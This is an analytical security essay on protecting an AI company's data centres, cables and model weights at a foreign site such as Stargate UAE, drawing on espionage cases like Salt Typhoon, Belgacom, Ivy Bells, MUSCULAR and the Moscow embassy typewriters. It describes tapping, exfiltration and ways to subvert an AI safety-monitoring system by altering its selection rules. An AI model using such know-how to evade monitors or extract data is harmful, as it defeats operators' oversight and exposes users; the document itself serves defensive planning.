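Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports that the Salt Typhoon hackers breached at least nine large American telecom and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and that their targets included the phone of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. In August 2025 the FBI said the wider campaign extended to 200 or more American organisations and 80 countries. China denies responsibility.

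It is unclear how much of this access remains. T-Mobile said it had removed its intruders, but in December 2024 a CISA official could not say for certain that the hackers had left every network. In August 2026 a House report found that three Chinese state carriers still had equipment and network links in the United States, which it connected to Salt Typhoon (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*).

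CISA commissioned a 111-page study of the telecom industry, then withheld it for four years from June 2022. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington campaign group, sued for its release and published a redacted version on 19 November 2026. The study found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks and said that attackers anywhere in the world could easily compromise them. Much of it concerns SS7, a protocol that telephone networks use to exchange instructions for routing calls. Engineers designed SS7 for a small group of operators who trusted one another, so a network may release information about a customer's phone without properly checking who requested it.

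Kevin Briggs, a former CISA official who helped commission the study, told Bloomberg that his superiors had blocked it to protect the agency's relationship with telecom companies. But CISA said in court that it had not adopted the recommendations because the study made technical claims without the information needed to verify them. The industry group CTIA replied that 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7. This answers only part of the criticism because, according to EPIC, the study also covers Diameter, the protocol that replaced SS7 for many functions in 4G networks.

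Senator Ron Wyden, who pressed for the study's release, argues that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. This is hard to show because, according to two former officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to enter the networks. Mandatory standards might still have helped if they had covered more than SS7.

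The United States has since moved away from mandatory standards. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, withdrew the safeguards it had adopted in response to Salt Typhoon (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz proposed a joint group of government and industry to write best practices, which would again be voluntary (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). The bill also provides for independent certification. An AI company could require this certification in its contracts with operators, but it should not assume that American regulation makes an American operator safer than an Emirati one.

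### Belgacom's engineers

Belgium's largest telecom operator, Belgacom, was majority-owned by the state and served the European Commission and the European Parliament. In September 2013 it disclosed that someone had hacked its internal systems. Days later Der Spiegel published leaked slides from Britain's GCHQ that described an operation, code-named Socialist, against the company. Britain and Belgium were NATO allies and, at the time, both members of the European Union.

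According to the leaked slides, GCHQ identified Belgacom engineers with extensive access and redirected their browsers to pages that installed spying software. One aim was to reach the routers of BICS, a Belgacom subsidiary that carried the traffic of mobile phone users travelling abroad. In 2018 Belgian newspapers reported that prosecutors had concluded that GCHQ was responsible and that Britain had refused to help the investigation. GCHQ never confirmed its role. The slides and the prosecutors' reported findings support each other, so this attribution is considerably stronger than the one in Athens.

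GCHQ did not need the company's consent or a secret function in its routers, because an engineer who can repair a router remotely can usually also copy its traffic, and so can anyone who controls the engineer's computer. If Americans administer a data hall in Abu Dhabi from California, their laptops need protection too, even though they are 13,000 kilometres from the building. A spy could find many of these engineers on a professional networking site.

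### Access functions in an AI data hall

Most servers contain a management controller, a separate computer that works even when the server is off. An administrator can use it to restart the server, view its screen or replace its software. In June 2025 CISA added a flaw in one widely used brand of controller to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting. The flaw let an outsider create an administrator account without logging in.

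The company in Abu Dhabi cannot easily do without these controllers, because it wants to keep the landlord's staff away from the machines, and the less it can do remotely, the more often someone has to enter the hall to work on a server. But the controllers usually have their own network, which planners can overlook when they set an egress limit. A thief who would need three weeks to send 2 terabytes of weights through a capped main connection could send them over an uncapped management link of 1 gigabit per second in about four and a half hours.

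Suppliers often ask for maintenance accounts to diagnose faults in cooling pumps, switches or racks of accelerators. These accounts tend to stay open after the fault is fixed. In The Intercept's version of the Athens case, an extreme example, the taps continued after the Olympics ended. The company should open each account for one job, record the session, and have its own system close the account at a fixed time, whether or not the supplier has finished.

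Logs are a more awkward problem because they can help both investigators and spies. Investigators in Athens had too few of them, while Salt Typhoon benefited from the detailed call records that American operators kept. An AI company can partly avoid this conflict by treating records of users and records of administrators separately. A million answers an hour, at 4 kilobytes each, add up to about 35 terabytes of text in a year. That text is valuable to a spy, and every extra month of it makes a theft worse. If administrators carry out 10,000 actions a day and each takes a kilobyte to record, a year of those records takes up less than 4 gigabytes. The company can delete users' prompts within days, unless the law or an open investigation requires it to keep them, and still keep records of administrators' actions for years.

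Safety monitoring is the function that most resembles lawful interception. The software reads prompts and answers, selects some by their content or the user's account, and passes them to a reviewer. Anyone who can alter its selection rules can have it pick out the prompts of a particular ministry or law firm instead. The company could reduce the damage by having the software send out only a warning and an account number, so that a reviewer has to make a separate, recorded request to read the text. It should also compare the rules actually running with an approved list, an equivalent check to one Vodafone could not make in Athens.

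Some governments test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and the testers may ask for accounts with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Instead of creating these accounts in Abu Dhabi, the company can give testers the same model on separate machines in its home country, where a stolen password would not lead to Emirati users' prompts. Giving a British or American tester an account on the Abu Dhabi system would also make it harder to refuse one to the host government, which could reasonably ask why foreigners may inspect a system on its territory when it may not. Testing at home misses any faults in the foreign installation, so testers may need an occasional supervised visit.

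### Chips that report their location

American export controls are hard to enforce once a chip has left the country. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. Several members of Congress want exported chips to be traceable, and some researchers have suggested ways to disable them remotely.

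China treated these proposals as a threat before any of them became law. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for locating and disabling chips was mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

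No public evidence has shown such a backdoor in the H20. China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, since it wants its companies to buy domestic chips. But Nvidia's denial and the lack of published evidence cannot settle the question for a Chinese or Emirati buyer, who would need to examine the chip and its software.

A location check can work without any means of controlling the chip. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described such a design in 2024. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Dubai, the chip cannot be in China, whose nearest border is more than 2,000 kilometres away. The chip's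 owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key. The exchange does not let the server stop the chip or read what it is processing.

This argument is sound for the measurement, but it does not cover the software that performs it. Whoever can send the chip approved updates could later add a shutdown command, but a maker with that power could do so even without a location check. The check itself therefore adds little to the maker's control, though a rule that the chip must stop working when the check fails would add a great deal.

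Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, which a system would verify before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A government could then stop the machines without sending a shutdown command, by declining to renew their licences. A hacker who took over the licensing service might stop machines in many countries at once. Depending on the design, a cut cable could also stop the machines in a data centre that had broken no rule.

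The Chip Security Act, the measure closest to becoming law, is much milder. Introduced in Congress in May 2025, it would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department a year to impose the requirement and counts periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site as a mechanism. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, reads the bill as letting the department choose among about four options, only one of which is location signals. The quoted definition supports this reading, and Newsroom America also lists inspections and statements by companies as alternatives.

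Congressional leaders agreed to attach the act and two other measures on chip exports to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to Faisal. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, calls this his first sign of support for the measures. As of 4 December, none of the three measures was law. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that Beijing had denounced the plan in July.

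American chip companies have also objected. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about this. At least a rough version seems possible, since in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. According to Faisal, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use the software, and that it can track processors for American government audits. G42's cloud business may well fall under this rule,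 and the Emirati side should ask what the software reports, to whom, and whether it can change anything on the chip.

For a site like Stargate UAE, audits would probably work better than location signals. The campus's location is known, the chips stay in their racks, and an inspector with a list of serial numbers can count them without a new function in any chip. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would give a cheating owner time to bring chips back before the inspector arrives. Surprise visits to the hall would solve this, provided that an employee escorts the inspectors and they do not connect anything to the machines. Location signals make more sense for small buyers in many countries, because inspectors could not visit them often.

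Rehman also wants the Commerce Department to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, which the act would permit but not require. The record would help investigators find smuggled chips, but anyone who stole it would learn which buildings contain the most AI hardware. If the Emirati authorities do spread Stargate over smaller sites to protect it from Iranian strikes, a stolen record would undo part of that protection.

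### Removing a function or restricting it

Leaving a function out is the safest choice if the company can do without it, but the function has to be absent from the system, not just switched off. Vodafone Greece had not bought lawful interception, but its exchanges could tap calls anyway. They could intercept without the record-keeping that should have come with that ability, which was worse than having both or neither. A buyer should ask for a list of functions that are installed but switched off, have the supplier remove those it does not need, and test a delivered machine to check that they are gone.

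An access function that can't be removed can have its own network, which staff reach only from dedicated computers with no email or web browser. GCHQ's method at Belgacom depended on engineers browsing the web on computers that could also reach the company's systems. Isolation slows work, and staff under pressure may bypass it, so a company should measure how long an urgent repair takes under this arrangement before relying on it.

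Requiring two people to approve an action helps against a bribed employee, and against a secret order if one of the two works outside the host country. In Athens, an approval step in Ericsson's form would not have helped, because the intruders never used the form. The machine that carries out the action therefore has to check both approvals itself. For example, a storage system should copy weights only if it receives two valid signatures from keys held on separate devices.

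Independent logs would have helped most in Athens. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software, so that an intruder in the exchange cannot alter its records. In an AI hall, servers could send a record of every administrative action to such a computer over a one-way link, and staff at the site could not delete it. Somebody also has to read the records. Prevelakis and Spinellis note that a statistical comparison of calls might have exposed the Athens taps, since calls to the intruders' phones coincided with calls by their targets. Vodafone had the data, but telecom companies used such analysis mainly for marketing.

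These measures suit different functions, and each has a cost.

| Function | Default at a foreign site | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Remote management of servers | Keep it on an isolated network with its own egress limit; two approvals to replace software | Fast repairs |
| Suppliers' maintenance accounts | Closed except during a recorded job | Unattended fixes at night |
| Stored prompts and answers | Delete within days unless the law or an investigation requires more | Evidence of misuse that emerges later |
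| Safety monitoring | Keep it; compare the running rules with an approved list | Some speed in changing the rules |
| Accounts for government testers | None; test the same model at home | Checks on the installation abroad, except during visits |
| Location checks on chips | Unannounced audits | Early warning of a missing chip |

Removing every function that an intruder might use would be a mistake. Without safety monitoring, the company might not notice that a customer was using the model to plan a cyberattack, or was collecting millions of answers to train an imitation. Without remote management, the company would depend more on the landlord's staff. If no outsider could test the model or count the chips, governments would have to take the company's word about what the model can do and how many chips there are.

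Safety monitoring will probably cause the most argument with customers. An Emirati ministry may refuse to let an American company's software select its prompts for review, for the same reasons Americans would object to an Emirati agency selecting theirs. The ministry could run the monitoring itself under rules both sides have approved, and report only the number and type of violations. The company would then depend on the ministry to report its own misuse. The company could limit that risk by offering an older model, or one without the abilities that most need monitoring.

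## Protecting the cables between sites

A company with several data centres has to move its own data between them over fibre it owns or leases. A host country may give a partner state access to such a line, as Germany did for the NSA in Frankfurt. Spies have also tapped lines without the owner's consent, most successfully where a line's users believed nobody could reach it.

### The Berlin Tunnel

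In the early 1950s the Soviet army in Germany moved much of its communication from radio, which Western agencies could pick up, to buried telephone cables. The CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, responded by digging a tunnel about 450 metres long from the American sector of Berlin to three cables under a road in the Soviet sector. They began recording in May 1955 and filled about 50,000 reels of tape in eleven months. According to the CIA's declassified history of the operation, transcribers were still working through the tapes in September 1958, more than two years after the tap ended.

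Soviet intelligence knew about the tunnel before anybody started digging. George Blake, an MI6 officer and Soviet agent, took the minutes at a planning meeting in December 1953 and gave the plan to the KGB. The KGB let the operation go ahead because any sudden change on the lines might have exposed him. It didn't warn the army, so Soviet officers kept talking on the lines. In April 1956, after heavy rain had damaged the cables, Soviet soldiers dug down to repair them and uncovered the tunnel as if by accident. A 1997 book, co-written by a former head of the CIA's Berlin base and Blake's KGB handler, concluded that the intercepted conversations were genuine.

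The army had no warning even though its own government knew about the tap. An AI company could be in the same position. If Emirati or American intelligence learned that a third country was copying traffic between two of the company's sites, it might not tell the company, either to protect a source or to see what the intruder was after.

### Ivy Bells

In 1971 the American submarine *Halibut* found a Soviet naval cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk, which the Soviet Union treated as its own waters. The cable linked the submarine base at Petropavlovsk with fleet headquarters in Vladivostok. Divers attached a recorder that picked up the signals without piercing the cable, and submarines returned for years to collect the tapes. The operation, code-named Ivy Bells, succeeded because Soviet commanders thought the line was safe and sent much of their traffic unencrypted.

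Ronald Pelton, an analyst who had left the NSA in 1979 with heavy debts, revealed the operation to the Soviet Union. He contacted the Soviet embassy in Washington in January 1980 and sold what he remembered for about $35,000. In 1981 satellite pictures showed Soviet ships over the site, and a submarine sent to check found the recorder gone. A jury convicted Pelton of espionage in 1986. His conviction is on the official record, but the details of the dives come mostly from *Blind Man's Bluff* (1998), for which Sherry Sontag and Christopher Drew interviewed former submariners.

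The technique would not work on a modern cable. Copper wires give off a magnetic field that a device outside the cable can detect. Glass fibre lets out almost no light, so a spy has to open the cable and bend or split the fibre. But the Soviet navy's mistake is easier to repeat. It relied on the cable's location to keep its messages secret, much as two of the world's largest internet companies later relied on private ownership of their lines.

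### MUSCULAR

In October 2013 The Washington Post published leaked documents about MUSCULAR, a joint operation in which GCHQ and the NSA copied data from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. The access point was in Britain, and a telecom operator, unnamed in the documents, made the access possible. Google and Yahoo had not agreed to it. According to an NSA tally from January 2013, the operation had sent 181,280,466 new records to the agency's headquarters in the previous 30 days, including metadata, text, audio and video. Many records can concern one person, so the total is a poor guide to how many people the operation affected. The NSA replied that it collected information only about valid foreign intelligence targets.

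Both companies already encrypted many connections between users and their front-end servers, but data moved between sites behind those servers unencrypted. An NSA sketch of Google's network marks where the encryption ended, with a smiley face beside it.

A link between data centres can be more valuable to a spy than a link to users because it also carries copies of stored data. When Yahoo moved old mailboxes between sites, years of email passed the tap at once. These transfers made up about a quarter of MUSCULAR's daily collection in early 2013, though NSA analysts complained that the transfers contained little of interest. An AI company's backups would pose a similar risk. If a busy service backed up a year's answers (about 35 terabytes) to a second site over a 100-gigabit-per-second line, they would all pass a tap in about 47 minutes.

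In the summer of 2013, after the first Snowden stories, Google had already sped up its plans to encrypt these links. By March 2014 it was telling users that it encrypted every Gmail message moving between its data centres. Yahoo finished encrypting its links the same month, and Microsoft promised to do so by the end of the year.

This closed the opening MUSCULAR had used. An agency copying light from the fibre now received encrypted data and could no longer pick out messages by their content. No public document shows whether the operation ended, shrank or switched to collecting the encrypted traffic.

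Encrypting traffic between sites did not block other ways of getting the data. The American government could still order the companies to hand it over under PRISM. An intruder on a server could read whatever the server could read, and anyone who stole the keys could decrypt the traffic. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents in which GCHQ described hacking Gemalto, a large maker of SIM cards, to copy the keys that protect mobile calls. Gemalto said intelligence agencies had probably breached its office network, but denied that they could have stolen keys on a massive scale.

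A company that rents a data hall should put its encryption device inside its own locked area, even if that means paying for a longer run of fibre. In a rented hall in Abu Dhabi, for example, the landlord may bring all the building's fibres into one shared room. If the company puts the device there, the short cable from that room to its servers carries readable data through the landlord's part of the building.

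### Cable repair ships

Fishing gear, anchors and earthquakes damage undersea cables often enough that companies keep repair ships on call. The crew hauls up the damaged section, cuts it out and splices in a new one. A repair would be good cover for installing a tap, because the crew already has a legitimate reason to open the cable at sea.

In May 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had warned companies including Google and Meta about S.B. Submarine Systems, a Chinese state-controlled company that repairs cables in the Pacific. Its ships had at times disappeared from satellite tracking, though patchy coverage could explain some of the gaps. Officials feared that crews could tap cables, map them for a later attack or steal the technology inside. Nobody has published evidence of a tap installed by a repair ship, and China has rejected the suspicion.

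Ivy Bells shows that a navy can tap a cable at sea, but collecting the data from a modern cable would be much harder. If a single pair of fibres carries 20 terabits a second, its traffic would fill a 30-terabyte drive in 12 seconds. The spies would have to either choose which traffic to keep, using equipment that runs unattended on the seabed, or lay their own cable to carry the copy ashore. A landing station offers electricity, cooling and staff, which may be why so many of the documented taps on fibre are on land.

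A company that leases capacity on a cable usually has no say in who repairs it. It can ask the cable's owner to report each repair and to compare the fibre's light loss before and after. An unexplained extra loss at the splice is worth investigating, but every splice loses some light, so a careful tap could look like an ordinary repair. Encryption costs less than guarding the seabed and also protects against taps on land.

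### Recording now to decrypt later

A spy who cannot read an encrypted message today can store it and try to decrypt it later. During the Second World War, the US Army collected copies of encrypted Soviet telegrams from commercial telegraph companies. The encryption would have been unbreakable if its makers had not printed some of the key pages twice. American codebreakers found the duplication and worked on the telegrams until 1980, in a project later called Venona. In 1949, messages sent in 1944 led them to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. The NSA released the decrypted telegrams in 1995.

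The same method could work on internet traffic. When two machines set up an encrypted connection, they normally agree on a secret key by exchanging public values. Anyone can record these values, but working out the key from them means solving a mathematical problem too hard for present computers. A large quantum computer could solve the problems used in older key-agreement methods. Many services delete each session's key when the session ends, so a thief who later breaks into the server can't find it there. Deleting the key does not stop someone who recorded the exchange and can later solve the problem.

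The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin 2026). A White House executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, warns of the same risk. Neither published warning says whose recordings the government has seen or which cables they came from. The claim is plausible because agencies that tap cables already store traffic, and RAMPART-A and Tempora show that the United States and Britain have had the means to do this.

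Whether a recording does harm depends on how long the secret stays valuable. Under a rule proposed by Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo, there is a problem if the time the secret must be kept, plus the time needed to switch to stronger encryption, is longer than the time until someone can break the old encryption.

Suppose an AI company will finish switching its links in six months, and an attacker records all the traffic on them until then. A user who asked the model about a hereditary illness would want that kept private for 30 years. A research plan is worth stealing for two years, after which competitors have probably found the idea themselves. The company's newest weights stay valuable for one year, until a comparable model is free to download. All these lifetimes are assumptions, counted from the day the item crosses the cable. The table shows how much of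 each lifetime would remain when the attacker manages to read an item sent just before the switch.

| Item | Stays valuable for | Attacker reads it 1 year from now | 2 years from now | 10 years from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's medical question | 30 years | 29.5 years left | 28.5 years left | 20.5 years left |
| Research plan | 2 years | 1.5 years left | 6 months left | None |
| Newest weights | 1 year | 6 months left | None | None |

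Model weights would fetch the highest price today, but an attacker who has to wait ten years to read them gains nothing, while a user's question is still private by then. A company that upgrades the links carrying weights first because of their commercial value would therefore leave its users exposed for longer, although they have the most to lose from a patient attacker.

Recording is also better suited to prompts than to weights because an incomplete set of prompts is still useful. A spy who records half of a million prompts has 500,000 complete questions, but a model probably will not run from half of its weights file.

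The assumptions can be wrong in either direction. An unreleased model may cross the cable months before anyone outside can match it, and a research idea may stay unknown to competitors for much longer than two years. The owner of a password in a recorded prompt can make it worthless by changing it, but some secrets, such as a medical history, cannot be changed.

Delay is risky because the attacker might break the old encryption before the company finishes switching. If the switch took three years and the attacker succeeded in two, the attacker would be able to read live traffic for the last year, including new weights. Storage costs would not deter a state from saving encrypted traffic until it could be read, since the year of answers in the earlier example would fit on a few large hard drives.

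### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Until recently, discussion of decrypting old recordings centred on quantum computers, which are still too small to do it. A mathematical discovery could make it possible on an ordinary computer. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

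Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, backed the central claim, calling the discovery new and valid and saying that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain a matter for national security. That should reassure bank customers more than AI companies, whose likely eavesdroppers are states.

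The public does not know which algorithms are affected or how badly. As of 6 December, neither the companies nor the US government had said whether the weaknesses break the algorithms or only weaken the assumptions behind them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). In guidance of 2 December, the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several methods that are widely used to secure websites and sign software. These methods are not necessarily the broken ones, because the NSA had never approved them for such networks and did not say in the guidance that anyone had weakened them.

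Anthropic had caused some confusion on 30 November by publishing a different result, about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new American standards for post-quantum encryption and signatures. Both rest on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the result offers no practical way to break the standards, but left Anthropic somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run. The joint statement says that the weaknesses in current encryption are unrelated to this result and do not affect the new standards. Johnson notes that the NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM.

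A company encrypting its links can choose between older methods, at least one of which has an undisclosed weakness, and newer standards that have been tested for less time. The newer standards are still the better choice, because the known result against them is theoretical. The company can also combine the two in a hybrid key exchange, in which two machines agree on one secret using an older method and another using ML-KEM, then mix them into a single key. An eavesdropper has to break both methods to recover that key.

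A company that owns both ends of a link can also have an employee carry a long random key from one site to the other on a small device, and the encryptors can mix it into every session key. The carried key involves no public exchange, so neither a quantum computer nor a shortcut in the mathematics of key exchange would recover it. Someone could still steal it from the courier or from one of the sites, so the company should combine it with a hybrid exchange. An eavesdropper would then need the stolen key and would also have to break both methods in the exchange.

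Once the machines share a key, they encrypt the data with a cipher, usually AES. Quantum computers threaten AES much less than they threaten key exchange, and a longer key can make up for the known advantage they would have. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Cryptographers study such versions to see how much security margin the full cipher has. The paper also describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Neither attack affected any system in use. Still, a company that buys an encryptor in 2027 may keep it for a decade, and should assume that somebody will find a problem with one of its algorithms in that time.

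### How fast to switch

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and to finish the critical ones sooner. It is unclear from the statement whether this includes data centres that others build or own. Several companies share the work at Stargate UAE, so a customer should ask which company is responsible for each link and by what date that link will switch.

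Governments are moving more slowly. Otto reports that an executive order moved the American federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish, and that only high-value and high-impact systems must have new key exchange by 2030 and new signatures by 2031. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) fits their account better, because it tells agencies to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030 and did not change that date after the discovery.

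Key exchange can come first because an attacker who records traffic now could decrypt it later by breaking the key exchange. An attacker who learns to forge signatures can impersonate a server or install false software from then on, but can't use the forgeries to decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and people who keep their devices up to date get it automatically. The lawyer in Mumbai may well have it between her browser and the AI service's front end, but the link from the front end to the data centre may not. As in 2013, the user can see how well the first connection is protected but has to take the company's word for the second.

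Encryptors between sites are specialised devices, and some cannot take new algorithms through a software update. New equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. An AI company does not have to follow this rule, but it can put the same requirement in its purchase contracts. Before signing, it should also test that staff can replace an algorithm on a working link without a visit from the manufacturer.

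### Two encryptors on every link

The SL5 draft calls for two encryptors on every link between sites. The first encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result. At the other end, two matching devices decrypt it in reverse order. Thiergart and colleagues took the idea from the NSA's "Rule of Two" for carrying classified data with commercial products. Each device must also meet the third of four levels in FIPS 140-3, an American government standard for encryption hardware, which includes protection against physical tampering. The NSA certifies stronger devices for government use, and according to the draft these may be preferable if the government cooperates. An American company would need Washington's consent to install them in a building in Abu Dhabi that a foreign company owns.

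Buying from two manufacturers offers no protection if both devices use the same key exchange and somebody breaks the mathematics behind it. The December disclosure makes this weakness more serious. The company can fix it at low cost by having one device use a hybrid key exchange and the other use keys that staff carry between the sites, as long as each product supports its method.

Two devices in a row also fail more often than one. If each is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the other, the link will be down for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 9. A safe device stops all traffic when it fails, and staff who need the link back quickly may be tempted to connect the fibre around it. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for encryptors among their open questions. Keeping a spare pair switched on at each site would remove most of the temptation, but would double the hardware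 cost.

Under the draft, a cable carrying traffic from the rooms where the weights are kept must run through a protected conduit once it leaves the secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted. That is feasible between two buildings on one campus. If the Emirati authorities spread Stargate UAE over smaller sites across the country, the company would have to rely on encryption for most of the distance.

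### Whether a long link can be safe from the strongest states

Encryption can probably secure even a long-distance link, though Thiergart and colleagues leave that question open. The company controls both ends, so it can choose strong methods and exchange keys by hand. No public case shows a state breaking modern link encryption by mathematics alone when the devices were sound and the keys well guarded. In the Juniper case, somebody had to change the software before the encryption could be broken.

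The first doubt is that a state may know of attacks that are not public. When IBM designed the DES cipher in the 1970s, it and the NSA understood a powerful method of attack that outside researchers did not publish until around 1990. The SL5 attacker is assumed to be years ahead of public knowledge in the same way. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found already existed, so an agency could have found them first.

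Many links can also share one weak point. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could afford a very large calculation against a number that millions of machines used in their key exchange. Doing this for one such number would have let an eavesdropper decrypt connections to about two-thirds of the surveyed virtual private networks, which organisations use to link offices. The researchers did not show that any state had done it. But a state might spend that much to break a method the whole industry uses, even if it would never spend it on one company's cable.

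An encryptor is also a computer, and it is connected to the public line, so someone who controls the cable can send it malformed data to try to trigger a flaw in its software. Adding a second encryptor from another supplier makes this attack much harder, since the attacker needs two different flaws. But the company's network is still connected to the public line, and an attacker who gets through both devices has a way into that network, which is worse than a tap. Even sound encryption leaves the amount and timing of traffic visible, and with AI services these can reveal something about what users are asking.

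The draft does not rely on an answer. It requires weights to stay in isolated rooms that are not allowed to connect directly to one another over a network, and any transfer above the cap on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted drives. These rules seriously hinder training one model at several sites, where machines exchange data constantly, but they hardly affect the delivery of a finished model. Carrying two terabytes on a day's journey moves as much data as a connection of about 185 megabits per second would in the same time.

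A drive can be stolen or copied on the way, and customs officers in Abu Dhabi may want to inspect it. The company should encrypt it under a random key that travels separately, and release the key only after the drive has reached the hall with its seals intact. Anyone who copied the drive at the airport would then have to break the cipher to read it. Users' prompts have to cross the cable, since nobody will wait a day for an answer, and they are the secrets that need protecting the longest.

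## Keeping model weights secret inside a foreign building

Model weights can travel to Abu Dhabi on encrypted drives without anyone reading them on the way. The machines there have to decrypt the weights to use them, and the building that houses the machines is on another state's land. Diplomats have long worked under the same conditions. They decide who enters an embassy, but the host country supplies its water and electricity, and the host's customs officers handle much of what arrives.

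### The typewriters in the Moscow embassy

In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly country had found an advanced Soviet listening device in equipment at its own embassy. The agency assumed that the Soviet Union would go to at least as much trouble against Americans. President Reagan approved a plan, code-named GUNMAN, to replace the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and examine the old machines at home. Most embassy employees believed they were getting an upgrade. According to the NSA's own history of the project, *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), staff moved about 10 tons of equipment in and 11 tons out, carrying most of it by hand because the Soviets switched off the embassy's lift after the first day.

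On 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil in the power switch of an IBM typewriter. X-rays showed circuits hidden in a metal bar that ran the length of the machine. Investigators eventually found 16 altered typewriters, 13 in Moscow and three in the consulate in Leningrad. The first had arrived in October 1976, so the devices had gone unnoticed for almost eight years. Soviet intelligence had probably installed them while Soviet customs held the typewriters.

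The device sensed the movement of the typewriter's parts, worked out most of the characters, and sent them by radio to a nearby listening post. It transmitted in very short bursts on frequencies close to those of Soviet television stations, and its operators could switch it off when American inspectors came. The inspectors also missed clues in 1978, when they found an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never established what it was for. A technician who examined typewriters that year X-rayed only the parts connected to the power supply, but the devices then in use ran on batteries.

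Many NSA specialists had expected to find a bug in the encryption equipment. But the typewriters were a better target because they handled the text before encryption. Soviet officials understood this risk and forbade their own staff to type classified documents on electric machines. In an AI data hall, the accelerator and the server that feeds it are the equivalent of the typewriter.

The FBI tried but failed to find out which offices had used the altered typewriters, because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years and staff moved to new posts about as often. As a result, nobody could say which secrets the Soviet Union had obtained. A company abroad can avoid this problem cheaply by recording where each machine has been and who has worked on it, and by keeping those records for as long as the site exists.

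The NSA also took apart and X-rayed the replacement machines before shipping them, and recorded anything unusual so it could compare the machines against that record when they came back. An AI company could do the same for the few machines that hold its encryption keys.

### The African Union's headquarters

China built and paid for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's computers had been sending their contents to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. According to the Mail & Guardian's account, the organisation's technicians became suspicious in January 2017 after seeing traffic peak between midnight and 2 a.m., when the building was almost empty. Le Monde also reported that technicians had removed hidden microphones from desks and walls, according to *African Union headquarters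 hack (2018)*, a summary by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE.

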